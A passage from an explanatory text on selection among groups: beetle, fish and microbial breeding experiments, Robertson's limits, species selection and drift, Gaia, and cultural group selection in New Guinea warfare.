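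For the same reason, a random control measures the drift in a selected line only if the number of successors per parent is as uneven in the control as in that line. If the control's populations each held 50 adults and every parent supplied as many groups as it could, 16 parents would fill the 48 vials and the effective number would be about 23. The control would then understate the drift in the high line. Estimating the range of accidental outcomes also requires several random lines, because each line provides only one outcome.

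Wade measured a second effect of random extinction by comparing populations that shared a parent with populations that did not. Random extinction and recolonisation turned a large part of the total variance in adult numbers into differences between families of populations. Selection among groups depends on these differences because successor populations inherit them.

Slatkin (1977), in *Gene Flow and Genetic Drift in a Species*, worked out why the source of the founders matters so much. Consider a gene variant with average frequency x, and let σ² be the variance of its frequency among the existing populations. If k founders all come from one parent population, the variance among new populations is

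(1 − 1/2k)·σ² + x(1 − x)/2k

The first term measures how much of the difference among parent populations persists in the new populations, which is 97 per cent with 16 founders. The second term reflects chance in which individuals become founders. If the founders come instead from a pool that mixes all the populations, the first term disappears and only the second remains.

In a second model, where migrants and founders all come from within the same set of populations, Slatkin found that extinction and recolonisation reduced the variety among populations, because each recolonisation spreads genes from one place to another. Random extinction can make families of populations distinct in the short run, but it also reduces the number of families.

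### A failure in fish

Baer and colleagues tried to repeat the beetle result with *Heterandria formosa*, a small fish that bears live young. They kept eight separate lines of four tanks each, and selected four lines for high numbers and four for low. Every six weeks they counted the fish and kept the two tanks with the most fish in each high line and the two with the fewest in each low line. Within each line, they mixed the fish from the two tanks and divided them among four new tanks.

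After six rounds the high lines averaged 160 fish per tank and the low lines 143, but two of the low lines ended above two of the high ones. The estimated group heritability was −0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.07.

The experiment was small, and simulations of the same design gave a less definite result. Fewer than 5 per cent of the simulated experiments produced a gap as small as the real one when the true heritability was 0.4, but 13 per cent did when it was 0.3. The data therefore rule out the strong inheritance seen in some beetle lines but are compatible with weaker inheritance, and a heritability of about 0.1 fitted best.

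Mixing the parents is one likely reason for the failure, since it removes the first term in Slatkin's expression. Baer and colleagues mixed them to limit inbreeding, which lowers population size without being an adaptation. Starting each tank with about 44 fish may also have contributed. In a 1980 beetle experiment by Wade and David McCauley, populations selected for high numbers responded when they started with 6 or 12 adults, but not with 24 or 48. However, Baer and colleagues thought it more likely that the fish lacked heritable interactions comparable to egg cannibalism.

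Timing may have mattered too. Fish numbers tended to swing up and down between counts. A tank counted just after a burst of births would look full, but six weeks later many of its females would not yet have bred. Selection would then have favored tanks because of when they were counted. Wade and Charles Goodnight had found in 1991 that beetle populations responded most to selection every second generation, and less to selection every generation or every third.

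Goodnight's *Multilevel selection* (2005) tabulates laboratory studies of group selection and reports a significant response in every one. The table omits the fish experiment, published five years earlier, so its perfect record overstates how reliably the method works. For a 2026 review, César Marín and colleagues screened nearly 3,000 articles and excluded studies that merely suggested group selection, according to Indiana University. These strict criteria remove weak positive claims, but a literature search cannot find unpublished failures.

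A 1985 experiment in Goodnight's table used only nine populations per treatment, each with 16 thale cress plants (*Arabidopsis thaliana*). Goodnight chose the three populations with the largest or smallest average leaf area, and each founded three new ones. For a control, he chose three at random. Any two new populations had a one-in-four chance of sharing a parent population, so the effective number was 4. Selection among groups still produced a significant response.

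### Selecting soil, pond water and bacteria

Swenson, Wilson and Elias (2000), in *Artificial ecosystem selection*, extended the method to communities of unknown composition. They grew thale cress in pots of soil, weighed the plants, and used soil from the pots with the heaviest or lightest plants to start the next generation of pots. They planted new seeds each time, so any inherited difference had to lie in the soil and its microbes. Plant weight in the high and low lines diverged over 16 generations. In a separate experiment, Swenson and colleagues selected small aquatic ecosystems for high or low acidity and again obtained a response.

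Plant weight in the soil experiment fluctuated widely from one generation to the next. Comparing high and low lines removes fluctuations that affect both, such as a change in the light or the seed, but it does not remove drift, which can separate two lines just as selection can. If one high line and one low line differed only by chance, the high line would still finish ahead half the time, so the evidence for selection depends on the size and persistence of the gap.

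*Direct quantification of ecological drift at the population level* (Fodelianakis, Valenzuela-Cuevas and colleagues, 2020) measured how far identical bacterial cultures diverge through random births and deaths alone. The researchers combined up to three strains of soil bacteria, divided each mixture among three flasks, and counted the cells every 20 minutes for up to four hours. They detected this drift in 19 to 43 per cent of 360 measurements, depending on the statistical threshold. Drift typically accounted for only 1.4 to 2 per cent of the variation between flasks.

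Those flasks started with millions of cells. Transferring that many cells creates nearly identical communities, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. Transferring only a few cells creates more variation, but the same sampling also lowers heritability by making successors less like their parents.

Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Engineering complex communities by directed evolution*, compared ways of breeding microbial communities by simulating each one on hundreds of sets of communities under identical conditions. The main procedures that experimenters had used did worse than simply letting a varied set of communities settle and keeping the best. The best community at the end of a breeding experiment may therefore be no better than one available at the start. Breeding worked better when they kept generating new variation around good communities, especially when they combined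 several ways of doing so.

In *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities* (2024), Arias-Sánchez and colleagues also added variation deliberately. They started with 29 communities of four known species each. Every four days they chose the 10 communities that best broke down an industrial pollutant and assembled 29 new ones with similar combinations of species. After 18 rounds, the best community outperformed the best one from the first round, so the procedure had done more than find the best of the original 29. Most of the species had not measurably changed, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from new combinations of species.

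A gain over the first round is a weaker test than a gain over control communities with randomly chosen parents. Bacteria can adapt to the flask, the medium and the transfer schedule during an experiment, which may improve or worsen a function. The control communities experience the same conditions, so for microbes the control must account for this shared adaptation as well as for drift.

### Fewer parents now, less variation later

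Choosing only the best groups as parents gives the largest immediate gain, but it also lowers the effective number and discards variation that later rounds could have used. In *A theory of limits in artificial selection* (1960), the animal-breeding geneticist Alan Robertson calculated how much this reduces the long-run gain.

The calculation is short for collectives that each copy one parent. The first round brings the usual response to selection, i·h²·σ. If no new variation arises, the response then shrinks with the inherited variance, by a fraction 1/N_e in each round, provided that the total spread among collectives stays about the same. The sum of all future responses is then

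i·h²·σ·[1 + (1 − 1/N_e) + (1 − 1/N_e)² + …] = N_e·i·h²·σ

Selection can thus move the average by at most N_e times the response in the first round. Robertson's limit for animals is 2N_e times the response in the first generation, because an animal carries two copies of each gene. Collectives with one parent reach half of their total response within about 0.7·N_e rounds, and animals reach half of theirs within at most 1.4·N_e generations.

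The table applies this to 48 collectives. It assumes that trait values are normally distributed and that each successor has a parent picked at random from the chosen collectives, so N_e equals the number of parents. Gains are in units of the initial h²·σ.

| Parents chosen from 48 | Gain after one round | Gain after five rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 15 |
| 24 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 19 |
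| 12 | 1.25 | 5.3 | 15 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Selecting five parents gives twice as much gain in the first round as selecting 24, and is still well ahead after five rounds. In the long run, selecting 24 gives more than twice as much gain as selecting five. Selecting half maximizes the long-run gain because i equals the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by the fraction chosen. Multiplying i by the number of parents gives 48 times the height of the curve, which is greatest at the median. But with 24 parents, even half of the eventual gain takes about 17 rounds, so choosing few parents is reasonable for an experiment of nine rounds.

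Selection on individual fruit flies supports the prediction about numbers. Jones, Frankham and Barker (1968) compared lines with different numbers of parents, up to 40 pairs. Lines with more pairs had begun to respond more by the twelfth generation. At equal intensity of selection, they were far ahead by the fiftieth, when all the lines were still responding.

The limit fits communities less well, because Robertson assumed that the effects of separate genes add up. Goodnight tested what happens when they do not, using communities of two flour beetle species selected for population size or emigration rate. Each treatment had two replicates, and the communities responded to selection in every case. When Goodnight separated the species, all the differences between selected lines disappeared. Pairing a selected species with an unselected partner restored the differences in emigration but not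 in population size. The gain in population size therefore depended on both partners, and a breeder who mixed species from different successful communities could lose it.

Mutation and new arrivals can replenish variation, contrary to another assumption, that selection only uses it up. Heritability can also rise. Doulcier and colleagues (2020) modelled communities of red and blue cells and selected for an even mixture. At first, random sampling of founders gave successors quite different colours from their parents. Over many generations the cells evolved interactions that restored the mixture from an uneven start, so successors came to resemble their parents more closely. When colour had no effect on which communities reproduced, one type of cell took over each community.

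Robertson's sum also leaves out change within collectives between rounds. In Wade's controls, that change cut the average population to a quarter of its starting size, and selection among populations had to offset this loss before it could produce any gain. The actual limit for a community can therefore be well below or well above N_e times the first response.

A few dozen groups, and only nine in the cress experiment, could respond so clearly because the selection was strong. Choosing five parents from 48 gives a selection differential of about 1.7. With a heritability of 0.5 and an effective number of 5, the response after four rounds is about five times the typical displacement by drift. An experimenter can keep the differential high by holding conditions constant and selecting groups on a single trait. With the fish, even this was not enough, because successors barely inherited the trait.

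## Species within a clade, and a biosphere without rivals

Outside the laboratory, nobody chooses which groups leave descendants, and the advantage a trait gives may be slight. Species provide the longest record of such groups. We can treat a clade, which is an ancestor and all its descendants, as a population whose members are species. A species reproduces when it splits in two and dies when it goes extinct. The palaeontologist Steven Stanley drew this analogy in a 1975 paper, which *A Conversation with Joyce Havstad about Species Selection* quotes.

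### Species selection and species drift

Species selection occurs when a trait affects how often species split or how long they last, and so changes the make-up of a clade. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, distinguishes a strict sense from a broad one. In the strict sense, the trait is a property of the species as a whole, such as the size of its geographic range. The broad sense also covers traits of organisms, such as body size or diet.

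By Jablonski's test, a trait belongs to the species if its effects do not depend on how it arises at lower levels. A wide geographic range protects a species from extinction whatever features of its organisms made the range wide. Range size also meets the other requirements for selection, since it varies and related species have more similar ranges than chance would produce. Among North American bivalves, the ranges of species alive in the Pliocene, which ended about 2.6 million years ago, help predict which species survived and whether their clades grew or shrank.

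Simpson (2016), in *The case for species selection*, rejects the idea that success among organisms adds up to success among species. If it did, the two would vary together, and Simpson finds no evidence that they do. That leaves only species selection and drift to explain changes within a clade. But species selection in Jablonski's broad sense doesn't require the two kinds of success to vary together. Large bodies could make a species more prone to extinction whether or not they help individual animals.

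Species drift is group-level drift in which the groups are species. It can affect later selection. Jablonski gives the example of marine snails, where the larvae of some species disperse widely and those of others stay nearby. If a few accidental extinctions change the proportions of the two kinds of species, they can change how fast the clade produces new ones.

### Does the small number of species make drift dominant?

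Stephen Jay Gould argued that most clades contain so few species at any one time that drift should matter more among species than among the organisms in a population. In *Analysis of diversity-dependent species evolution using concepts in population genetics*, Kaj, Glémin and colleagues (2021) put the relevant number of species at perhaps 100 or 1,000, whereas the effective number of organisms in a species is usually well above 10,000.

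Jablonski sides with Gould but reports a contrary argument from Simpson and Müller (2012), in *Species selection in the molecular age*. They take the rarity of sustained trends in the fossil record as a sign that species drift is a minor factor. The reasoning has some force, because strong drift would make a clade's average trait wander, and some of that wandering would look like a trend.

However, selection that keeps changing direction would also make sustained trends rare, and Simpson and Müller found a possible example. They estimated species selection on two traits in labrid fishes, the group that includes wrasses and parrotfish. Species whose males and females differ in colour diversified consistently faster than the others. For the parrotfish's grinding throat jaw, the selection coefficient oscillated around zero, and for about 10 million years species with the jaw diversified more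 slowly than species without it.

A coefficient that oscillates around zero could be a product of drift. If it is calculated from the splits that actually occurred, it includes the same accidental covariance as the Price equation. The scarcity of trends is therefore inconclusive unless we know how much drift to expect from a given number of species.

### Chevin's model of selection and drift among species

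Chevin (2016), in *Species selection and random drift in macroevolution*, used speciation and extinction rates to derive the expected and random parts of the change. The derivation starts from a birth–death process, in which each species splits at rate λ and becomes extinct at rate μ. Chevin approximated this process by a diffusion, a continuous random motion with the same average change and variance. Kaj and colleagues later rederived some of these results more rigorously for a trait with two forms, and the equations below follow their version.

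The equations use two combinations of the rates. Net diversification, d = λ − μ, measures how fast species of a given form multiply. Turnover, τ = λ + μ, measures how often anything happens to them. If a clade has R species, the selection coefficient of form A against form B is

s = (d_A − d_B) − (τ_A − τ_B)/R

When a share p of the species has form A, selection changes that share at the rate s·p(1 − p). Drift adds a variance per unit of time of

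p(1 − p)·[τ_A(1 − p) + τ_B·p]/R

The species-level counterpart of N_e is R divided by the expression in square brackets. Drift is stronger when there are fewer species and when they turn over faster. If both forms have equal speciation and extinction rates and we measure time in average species lifetimes, τ is 2 and N_e is half the number of species.

The second term in s penalises turnover, most heavily in small clades. Suppose five of ten species have form A. Adding one more species with form A raises the form's share from 5/10 to 6/11, or by 4.5 percentage points, whereas losing one lowers it to 4/9, or by 5.6 points. If splits and extinctions are equally common, they lower a form's share on average, and the effect is larger for the form that has more of both.

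Suppose form A speciates at a rate of 0.30 per million years and goes extinct at 0.20, while form B speciates at 0.12 and goes extinct at 0.06. A has higher net diversification (0.10 against 0.06) but also higher turnover (0.50 against 0.18). The coefficient is 0.04 − 0.32/R, so selection favours A only in clades of more than eight species. The table assumes that half the species have each form.

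| Species in the clade | s per million years | Change in A's share from selection, points per million years | Typical accidental change over one million years, points | Time for selection to match drift, million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.040 | −1.0 | 14.6 | 210 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 10.3 | never |
| 40 | 0.032 | +0.8 | 4.6 | 33 |
| 400 | 0.039 | +1.0 | 1.5 | 2 |

The last column holds the number of species and the variation among them constant. At these rates, however, the number of species in a clade would double about every nine million years, so most of the drift would occur while the clade was small. Some clades won't last long enough to grow. Four species of form A have a 20 per cent chance of leaving no descendants in the long run, compared with 6 per cent for four of form B, even though A multiplies faster on average.

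Even for clades this small, a continuous approximation gives extinction risks of 20 and 7 per cent, close to the exact figures. Soewongsono and Landis (2024), in *A Diffusion-Based Approach for Simulating Forward-in-Time State-Dependent Speciation and Extinction Dynamics*, compared diffusions with simulated trees in which a species' geographic range affects its speciation and extinction. The two methods gave comparable results.

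Besides drift, trait changes within species can hinder selection among species. Kaj and colleagues note that species may change a trait about as often as they split or die out, whereas mutation is usually slow compared with selection on organisms. These frequent changes make traits less heritable among species. If species in a large clade changed from A to B at a rate of 0.02 per million years and never changed back, A's share of species would settle at half despite its advantage. At a rate of 0.04 or more, A would disappear.

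### How crowding changes the advantage

Clades do not grow indefinitely. Kaj and colleagues therefore add a ceiling c on the number of species, and let net diversification fall to zero as the clade approaches it. When the ceiling is the same for both forms, the selection coefficient becomes

s = (d_A − d_B)(1 − R/c) − (τ_A − τ_B)/R

With a ceiling of 100 species and the rates above, selection favours A only when the clade has between 9 and 91 species. In a smaller clade, the penalty from turnover outweighs A's gain from faster diversification. In a nearly full clade, that gain almost vanishes but the penalty remains. A could therefore spread while the clade expands and then slowly decline, with no change in the species themselves. The decline would be hard to detect, because the magnitude of N_e·s at the ceiling is only about 1.

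If the two forms have equal net diversification, there is a simple formula for the chance that A takes over, provided that the clade itself survives. Starting from a share x, it is

τ_B·x/[τ_A(1 − x) + τ_B·x]

A neutral form that starts in one of 20 species has a 5 per cent chance of spreading to the whole clade. The chance falls to 2.6 per cent if the form doubles turnover and rises to 9.5 per cent if it halves turnover. Kaj and colleagues cite polyploidy, the doubling of a genome, as a trait that recent work links to higher turnover but not to a different net diversification rate.

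Crowding may also affect one form more than the other, in which case selection for the form that tolerates crowding better strengthens as the clade fills. Kaj and colleagues suggest this could explain "dead-end" traits such as self-fertilisation in plants. Biologists have usually assumed that self-fertilising species die out faster than they split, and that the trait persists because other species switch to it. Self-fertilising species might instead diversify well when few other species are around and decline only later. Consistent with this, self-fertilising species of *Capsella*, a genus in the cabbage family, are more sensitive to competition than their outcrossing relatives.

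### Telling a trend from a random walk

Applying Chevin's equations requires knowing the rates, but palaeontologists often have only the history of one trait in one clade. In the early 1970s David Raup, Gould, Thomas Schopf and Daniel Simberloff asked how much of such a history chance could produce. *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation* (Mix, 2022) recounts that they met at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and simulated clades in which species split and died out at random. The resulting family trees resembled real ones, and the group stressed that random processes can generate a good deal of apparent order.

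Stanley and colleagues later objected that the simulated clades were too small to represent the rise and fall of whole orders. Jablonski accepts that they may be right, but notes that the clades averaged about four species, roughly the size of most genera. For groups of that size, the simulations are a reasonable guide, and a steady-looking change is weak evidence of selection.

In 1977 Raup proposed comparing long trends with a random walk, in which each step is independent of the last. Fred Bookstein developed the comparison in 1987. An excursion test of this kind measures the greatest distance a trait reaches from its starting value. For a walk of n steps, each with standard deviation σ, this distance exceeds about 2.24·σ·√n in 5 per cent of cases and stays below about 0.62·σ·√n in another 5 per cent. An excursion above the upper limit suggests a directional cause, and one below the lower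 limit suggests that something has held the trait in place.

Mix distinguishes two conclusions that such a test can support. A minimal trend is a change too large for sampling error to explain, so the trait really did change. A directed trend is a change that is also too large for a random walk to explain. Suppose the average shell length in a series of fossils increases by 6 millimetres over 25 steps, sampling error is about 1 millimetre, and the true length typically changes by 1 millimetre per step. The shells did get longer, so there is a minimal trend. But a random walk would have to move about 11 millimetres to count as unusual, so there is no directed trend.

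Short histories make directed trends hard to find. For the expected change to reach the upper limit, a consistent push has to be about 0.2σ per step over 100 steps, 0.45σ over 25, and 0.9σ over six. The last figure is nearly as large as the accidental steps, so failing the test over a few generations of AI products is poor evidence that selection was absent.

Passing the random-walk test does not identify a cause either. Mix emphasises that the size of a directed trend measures the strength of the evidence for selection, not the strength of selection for the trait. A cooling climate or selection on a correlated trait could produce the same trend. The random walk may also be the wrong comparison if the trait has a limit. According to Jablonski, the best explanation for the rise in average mammal size is that mammals began close to the smallest workable size, so random change could take them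 far only towards larger sizes. The most common mammal size has stayed small throughout their history and is about 100 grams today.

One way to detect a limit of this kind is to look at both ends of the distribution. If selection generally favoured larger species, the smallest would tend to disappear, whereas random spread away from a limit leaves them in place. Better evidence comes from several clades that acquired the same trait independently. If they repeatedly outgrow their closest relatives without the trait, chance becomes a less likely explanation.

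### A biosphere with no rivals

The Earth as a whole has no relatives to compare it with. In the 1970s James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed that living things regulate the planet's temperature and atmosphere in ways that keep it habitable, and they called this self-regulating system Gaia. Richard Dawkins objected in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that natural selection could not have built it. He argued that selection would have required many planets with life, most of which had died out because their regulation failed, and that successful biospheres would have had to pass on their means of regulation to new ones.

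The Price equation leads to the same conclusion, because with only one collective the selection term is zero whatever happens.

Dawkins also argued that, within the biosphere, a plant that used resources to make a gas for the good of the planet would lose out to neighbours that did not. Selection between biospheres could not offset this, because there were no rival biospheres. Lovelock replied with Daisyworld, an imaginary planet on which black and white daisies compete for space. Black daisies warm their surroundings and white ones cool them, and ordinary competition between the two keeps the temperature steady. Regulation can therefore arise as a by-product, without putting the organisms responsible at a disadvantage. But by-products can also destabilise a planet, and Daisyworld does not explain why the Earth should have acquired stabilising ones.

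### Selection through survival alone

W. Ford Doolittle, a biologist who had criticised the Gaia hypothesis in the early 1980s, defended it in 2014. He argued that natural selection does not need reproduction, because if some members of a population have traits that help them persist, those traits become more common among the survivors.

Suppose a thousand planets are inhabited. If half have biospheres with a 50 per cent chance of surviving each billion years, and half have biospheres with a 90 per cent chance, about 31 of the fragile biospheres and 328 of the robust ones will remain after four billion years. The robust share will have risen from 50 to 91 per cent. The population in Doolittle's argument consists of entities that only survive or die out, rather than rivals that reproduce. These entities need not compete or even interact.

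*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026) also defends selection without reproduction, but it still requires enough units to avoid drift, and one planet is not enough. If there are many surviving biospheres, the argument can make regulation among them unsurprising. The Earth's survival adds little evidence, because people could only exist on a planet whose biosphere had lasted.

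Cumulative adaptation is harder without reproduction. Doolittle is right that survivors have more time to acquire further helpful traits, but each biosphere has to acquire every trait for itself. Suppose that stable regulation needs three traits, each with a 1 in 25 chance of arising in a given biosphere. If they arise independently, only one biosphere in 15,625 will have all three. Reproduction removes most of this difficulty, since a trait that arises once can spread to many descendants, any of which may then acquire the next.

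Doolittle later proposed treating the planet's chemical cycles, rather than the biosphere as a whole, as the units of selection. The nitrogen cycle, for example, persists even as different microbes take over its steps. A single biosphere then contains more than one unit, but it is less clear that the cycles are alternatives to one another. A cycle might also persist because it is useful to the microbes involved rather than because it stabilises the planet.

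### Selection through repeated resets

Timothy Lenton and colleagues describe sequential selection, in which one biosphere's successive arrangements take the place of rivals that exist together. On their account, life and its environment settle into some arrangement. If it destabilises the conditions life depends on, widespread extinctions follow and the survivors form a different arrangement. This continues until a stable arrangement appears, which then lasts.

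This can produce long periods of stability even if stable arrangements are rare. Suppose one arrangement in 20 is stable and lasts a billion years on average, while the others last 10 million. In the long run, the planet spends about 84 per cent of its time in stable arrangements. This requires no inheritance, because it happens only because unstable arrangements end sooner.

For the same reason, the process may accumulate nothing. If stability again needs three traits, each with a 1 in 25 chance per attempt, and each reset erases everything, getting all three together takes 15,625 attempts on average. If every trait survives the resets once it appears, the average falls to about 45. Cumulative adaptation therefore depends on what carries over from one attempt to the next.

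Papale and colleagues simulate a simplified case in which units' effects outlast them. An environment produces two types of unit, and each type alters the environment so that it produces more of that type. At intervals, all the units die, but their effects on the environment remain. The type that alters the environment more effectively can therefore become more common, even though no unit has a parent. They call the underlying stability memory, a property of the whole population that can serve the same function as inheritance. However, selection in their model acts among many units, and the model adds no new types, so it shows a change in proportions rather than the construction of something new.

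On Earth, microbes and their genes could carry traits through a global catastrophe, which would make the lower figure more relevant. But a collapse may not preserve the useful parts of a failed arrangement, and what survives may depend on which organisms happened to find refuge. Lenton and colleagues combine the two replies. They propose that resets continue until the biosphere reaches a stable state, and that surviving then gives it time to acquire further stabilising traits. The biosphere still has no rivals in this second stage, so no other can replace it if the next major innovation destabilises the planet instead.

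## Competing societies in New Guinea

Human societies, unlike the biosphere, have neighbours that can replace them. Small farming groups in New Guinea still fought wars well into the twentieth century, and ethnographers recorded which groups had recently disappeared. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used these records in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* to test a common assumption in anthropology, that a custom can exist because it benefits the whole society. They asked whether groups replaced one another fast enough for competition between them to produce such customs.

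In cultural group selection, the competing groups differ in what their members learn from one another rather than in their genes.

### How often groups disappeared

A group counted as extinct when it stopped existing as a social unit, even if most of its members survived. Turchin writes in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that a clan among the Mae Enga of the highlands typically became extinct when it lost a war to a neighbour and most of its members scattered to other clans where they had relatives. Still, the anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt estimated that 35 per cent of Mae Enga men died of war-related causes.

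Five regions had records good enough for a calculation. Among the Mae Enga, 5 of 14 clans disappeared in 50 years, which is 36 per cent, or 18 per cent per human generation of 25 years.

| Region | Groups | Extinctions | Years covered | Per cent extinct per 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mae Enga | 14 | 5 | 50 | 17.9 |
| Maring | 13 | 1 | 25 | 7.7 |
| Mendi | 9 | 3 | 50 | 16.7 |
| Fore and Usurufa | 8 to 24 | 1 | 10 | 10.4 to 31.3 |
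| Tor | 26 | 4 | 40 | 9.6 |

Turchin gives a median of 16.7 per cent and a range of 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, so at least one estimate is lower than any in the table.

These rates are based on a total of 14 extinctions. Pooling the regions gives a rate of about 13 per cent per generation, but with so few extinctions the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 23 per cent. The estimate could also be too low if survivors forgot some vanished groups, or too high if ethnographers chose to study unusually warlike peoples.

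### From extinction rates to spreading times

Soltis and colleagues concluded that a single group-beneficial trait would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through the groups of a region. A simple calculation shows why it would take this long.

Suppose that 16.7 per cent of the groups without the trait go extinct in each human generation, that groups with the trait never do, and that every surviving group is equally likely to found the replacements. The ratio of groups with the trait to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.167), or 1.2, per generation. If the trait starts in one of 20 groups, the ratio is 1 to 19. For 19 of the 20 to have it, the ratio must become 361 times larger, which takes

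ln 361 / ln 1.2 ≈ 32 generations

or about 800 years. With the highest extinction rate in the table the answer is about 400 years, and with the lowest about 1,800.

If a sixth of the groups disappear every 25 years, a group lasts 150 years on average, so 500 to 1,000 years is only about three to seven group lifetimes, or collective generations. So few are enough because the calculation assumes that the trait protects groups completely from extinction, which is the largest possible advantage.

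Real customs would rarely protect a group so well. Clans also lost wars because they were outnumbered, because an ally failed to arrive or because of an unlucky ambush. If 15 per cent of groups with the trait and 18 per cent of the others went extinct each generation, the trait would need about 4,100 years to spread, or 27 group lifetimes. Soltis and colleagues partly allowed for this objection by presenting their estimate as a minimum. They concluded that cultural group selection was too slow to explain customs that change within a few centuries, though it might explain slower developments such as the growth of complex societies over millennia.

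### Chance in a region with nine groups

The spreading time describes an average over many groups. In a region with only a few groups, a useful custom may disappear if the only clan that has it dies out. The Moran formula for fixation probability applies here too, with r as the ratio of the two extinction rates, which is 1.2 for rates of 18 and 15 per cent.

Among nine groups, as in the Mendi records, a custom with this advantage has a 21 per cent chance of spreading from one group to all, compared with 11 per cent for a custom with no effect. Among 26 groups, as in the Tor records, the chances are 17 and 4 per cent. If helpful and equally harmful customs arise equally often, about one in five of the customs that spread to all nine groups makes extinction more likely, compared with about one in a hundred of those that spread to all 26.

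The time a custom took to spread would not show that it was useful either. When a custom with no effect happens to take over nine groups, it takes about seven group lifetimes on average, or 1,100 years, which is close to the upper end of the estimate for a beneficial trait. Spreading by luck becomes much slower than spreading by strong selection only when there are many more groups.

### How groups stay different

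The calculation also assumes that groups with and without the trait remain distinct for centuries, although people marry across clan boundaries and defeated clans scatter among their neighbours. In the formal models, even a little migration could greatly weaken selection between groups. Cultural differences can survive much more migration than genetic ones, because newcomers can adopt local customs.

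One reason is conformity, the tendency to do what most people nearby do. Suppose that two villages have opposite customs and exchange 10 per cent of their members in each generation. If every child copies one villager at random, the difference between the villages shrinks by a fifth per generation, and only about a tenth of it is left after ten generations. If every child instead looks at three villagers and follows the majority, one of the customs settles at about 94 per cent in one village and 6 per cent in the other, and the villages stay different indefinitely despite the continuing migration.

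Sanctions have a similar effect. Newcomers have a reason to follow any local rule if they expect a fine, a beating or a failed marriage negotiation for breaking it. Punishment can therefore preserve harmful customs as well as useful ones, and neighbouring groups may keep different rules because of events no one remembers. Boyd and Richerson (2010), in *Transmission coupling mechanisms*, argue that selection among such self-enforcing customs can work despite migration, provided people adapt to local customs faster than migrants bring in new ones.

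The role of conformity is disputed. *Why humans might help strangers* cites models in which nonconforming learners displace conforming ones, and others in which conformity hinders the evolution of helping. Conformity protects whatever is already common, so a helpful custom that begins with a few people may never become established in any group. The objection is weaker against explanations that rely on sanctions or the practical disadvantages of acting differently from others, because neither depends on a general preference for conformity.

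Even lasting cultural differences may have little effect on which groups survive if the competing groups share the same culture. Turchin points out that the wars that destroyed clans were mostly fought within an ethnolinguistic group, whose members share a language and much of their culture. Whole ethnolinguistic groups rarely disappeared, and New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. In his view, rugged mountains and dense forest kept warfare small in scale, so it did little to favour the customs that hold large societies together. On open plains such as the Eurasian steppe, by contrast, one people could displace others over thousands of kilometres.

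A high extinction rate can coexist with weak selection. If neighbouring clans have the same rules about marriage or revenge, which clan wins does not affect those rules. Clans may still differ in leadership or in how well they keep alliances, and selection could act on those differences. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) accept that selection among tribes cannot by itself explain human cooperation, since there is much conflict inside tribes and people also cooperate on far larger scales.

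The survival of many languages is weaker evidence than Turchin's argument implies, because a custom can cross a language boundary without either language dying out.

### Spreading without extinction

*Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* distinguishes three ways in which a group's culture can replace others: the group grows faster, it defeats its rivals, or its neighbours copy it. Copying can be much faster than the other two. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), Boyd and Richerson extended a standard model, in which people imitate those who are doing better than themselves, from one isolated population to a population divided into groups.

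In an isolated group, a poor custom can persist because the first person to abandon it loses out. Suppose that two people who both follow the old custom earn 2 each, two who both follow a new one earn 3 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing, so a lone convert earns nothing. Followers of the new custom earn more on average only once more than 40 per cent of the group has adopted it, so it can't get started by imitation within the group.

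The new custom can spread from a neighbouring group that already follows it. Members of that group earn 3, and people across the boundary can see that they are better off. If enough of these people copy their neighbours to bring the new custom above 40 per cent in their own group, imitation within the group completes the change. Their group can then influence the next one.

Suppose that 20 groups live in a row, the custom begins near the middle, and each group takes one human generation to convert its neighbour. The custom reaches both ends in ten generations, or 250 years, compared with 800 years in the extinction example. If each conversion takes five years, it reaches them in 50. The speed depends on how much contact groups have and on how easily outsiders can recognise what made a group successful. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts radio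 antennas, which rival fishing gangs can see and copy, with an effective bookkeeping system, which they can't. The bookkeeping system might still spread, but only if gangs without it tended to fail.

Copying also reduces the differences between groups. Suppose that in each generation every group moves a tenth of the way towards the regional average in all its customs. The variance between groups then falls by 19 per cent per generation. Less than a quarter of it remains after seven generations, and about a thousandth after the 32 generations of the extinction example. Wars may continue at the same rate, but it matters less and less which group wins them. Conformity and sanctions slow this loss, but they also make it harder for a group to adopt a better custom.

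Imitation can also reduce the effective number of groups. If 10 of 20 groups adopt the whole organisation of one admired neighbour and the others keep their own, the admired group has 11 successors, counting itself. The effective number falls to about 3.5, although no group has disappeared.

Groups that copy selectively lose less variety. A group can take a rule for settling feuds from one neighbour and a way of sharing land from another, and in Boyd and Richerson's model, beneficial norms from different groups can combine in this way. If groups spread only by replacing one another, a region would lose one of the two norms unless a single group invented both.

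Selective copying makes it less clear what is being selected. Santana, Patel and colleagues (2016) point out that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits, as when a religion absorbs parts of another, and that competition between groups might not explain which ones. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* classes copying as a decision process because no selection takes place in terms of biological fitness. But a group that copies most of a neighbour's organisation is in effect that neighbour's successor, so copying on that scale can count as collective-level selection. When a group borrows only one rule, just that rule has spread, so the population to study consists of rules rather than groups.

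### Later tests

Later researchers have mostly tested whether present-day cultures show the patterns that cultural group selection would produce. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, recorded the beliefs and cooperative dispositions of 759 people from nine clans in four Kenyan pastoral groups, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. People were more willing to cooperate with members of other groups whose culture was more similar to their own. The theory predicts this, because competition between groups with similar norms has less cultural difference to act on.

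The result may also arise because groups that trade and intermarry become more alike and friendlier, without either replacing the other. There is also less evidence about groups than the number of people interviewed suggests, since nine clans form only 36 pairs and each clan appears in eight of them.

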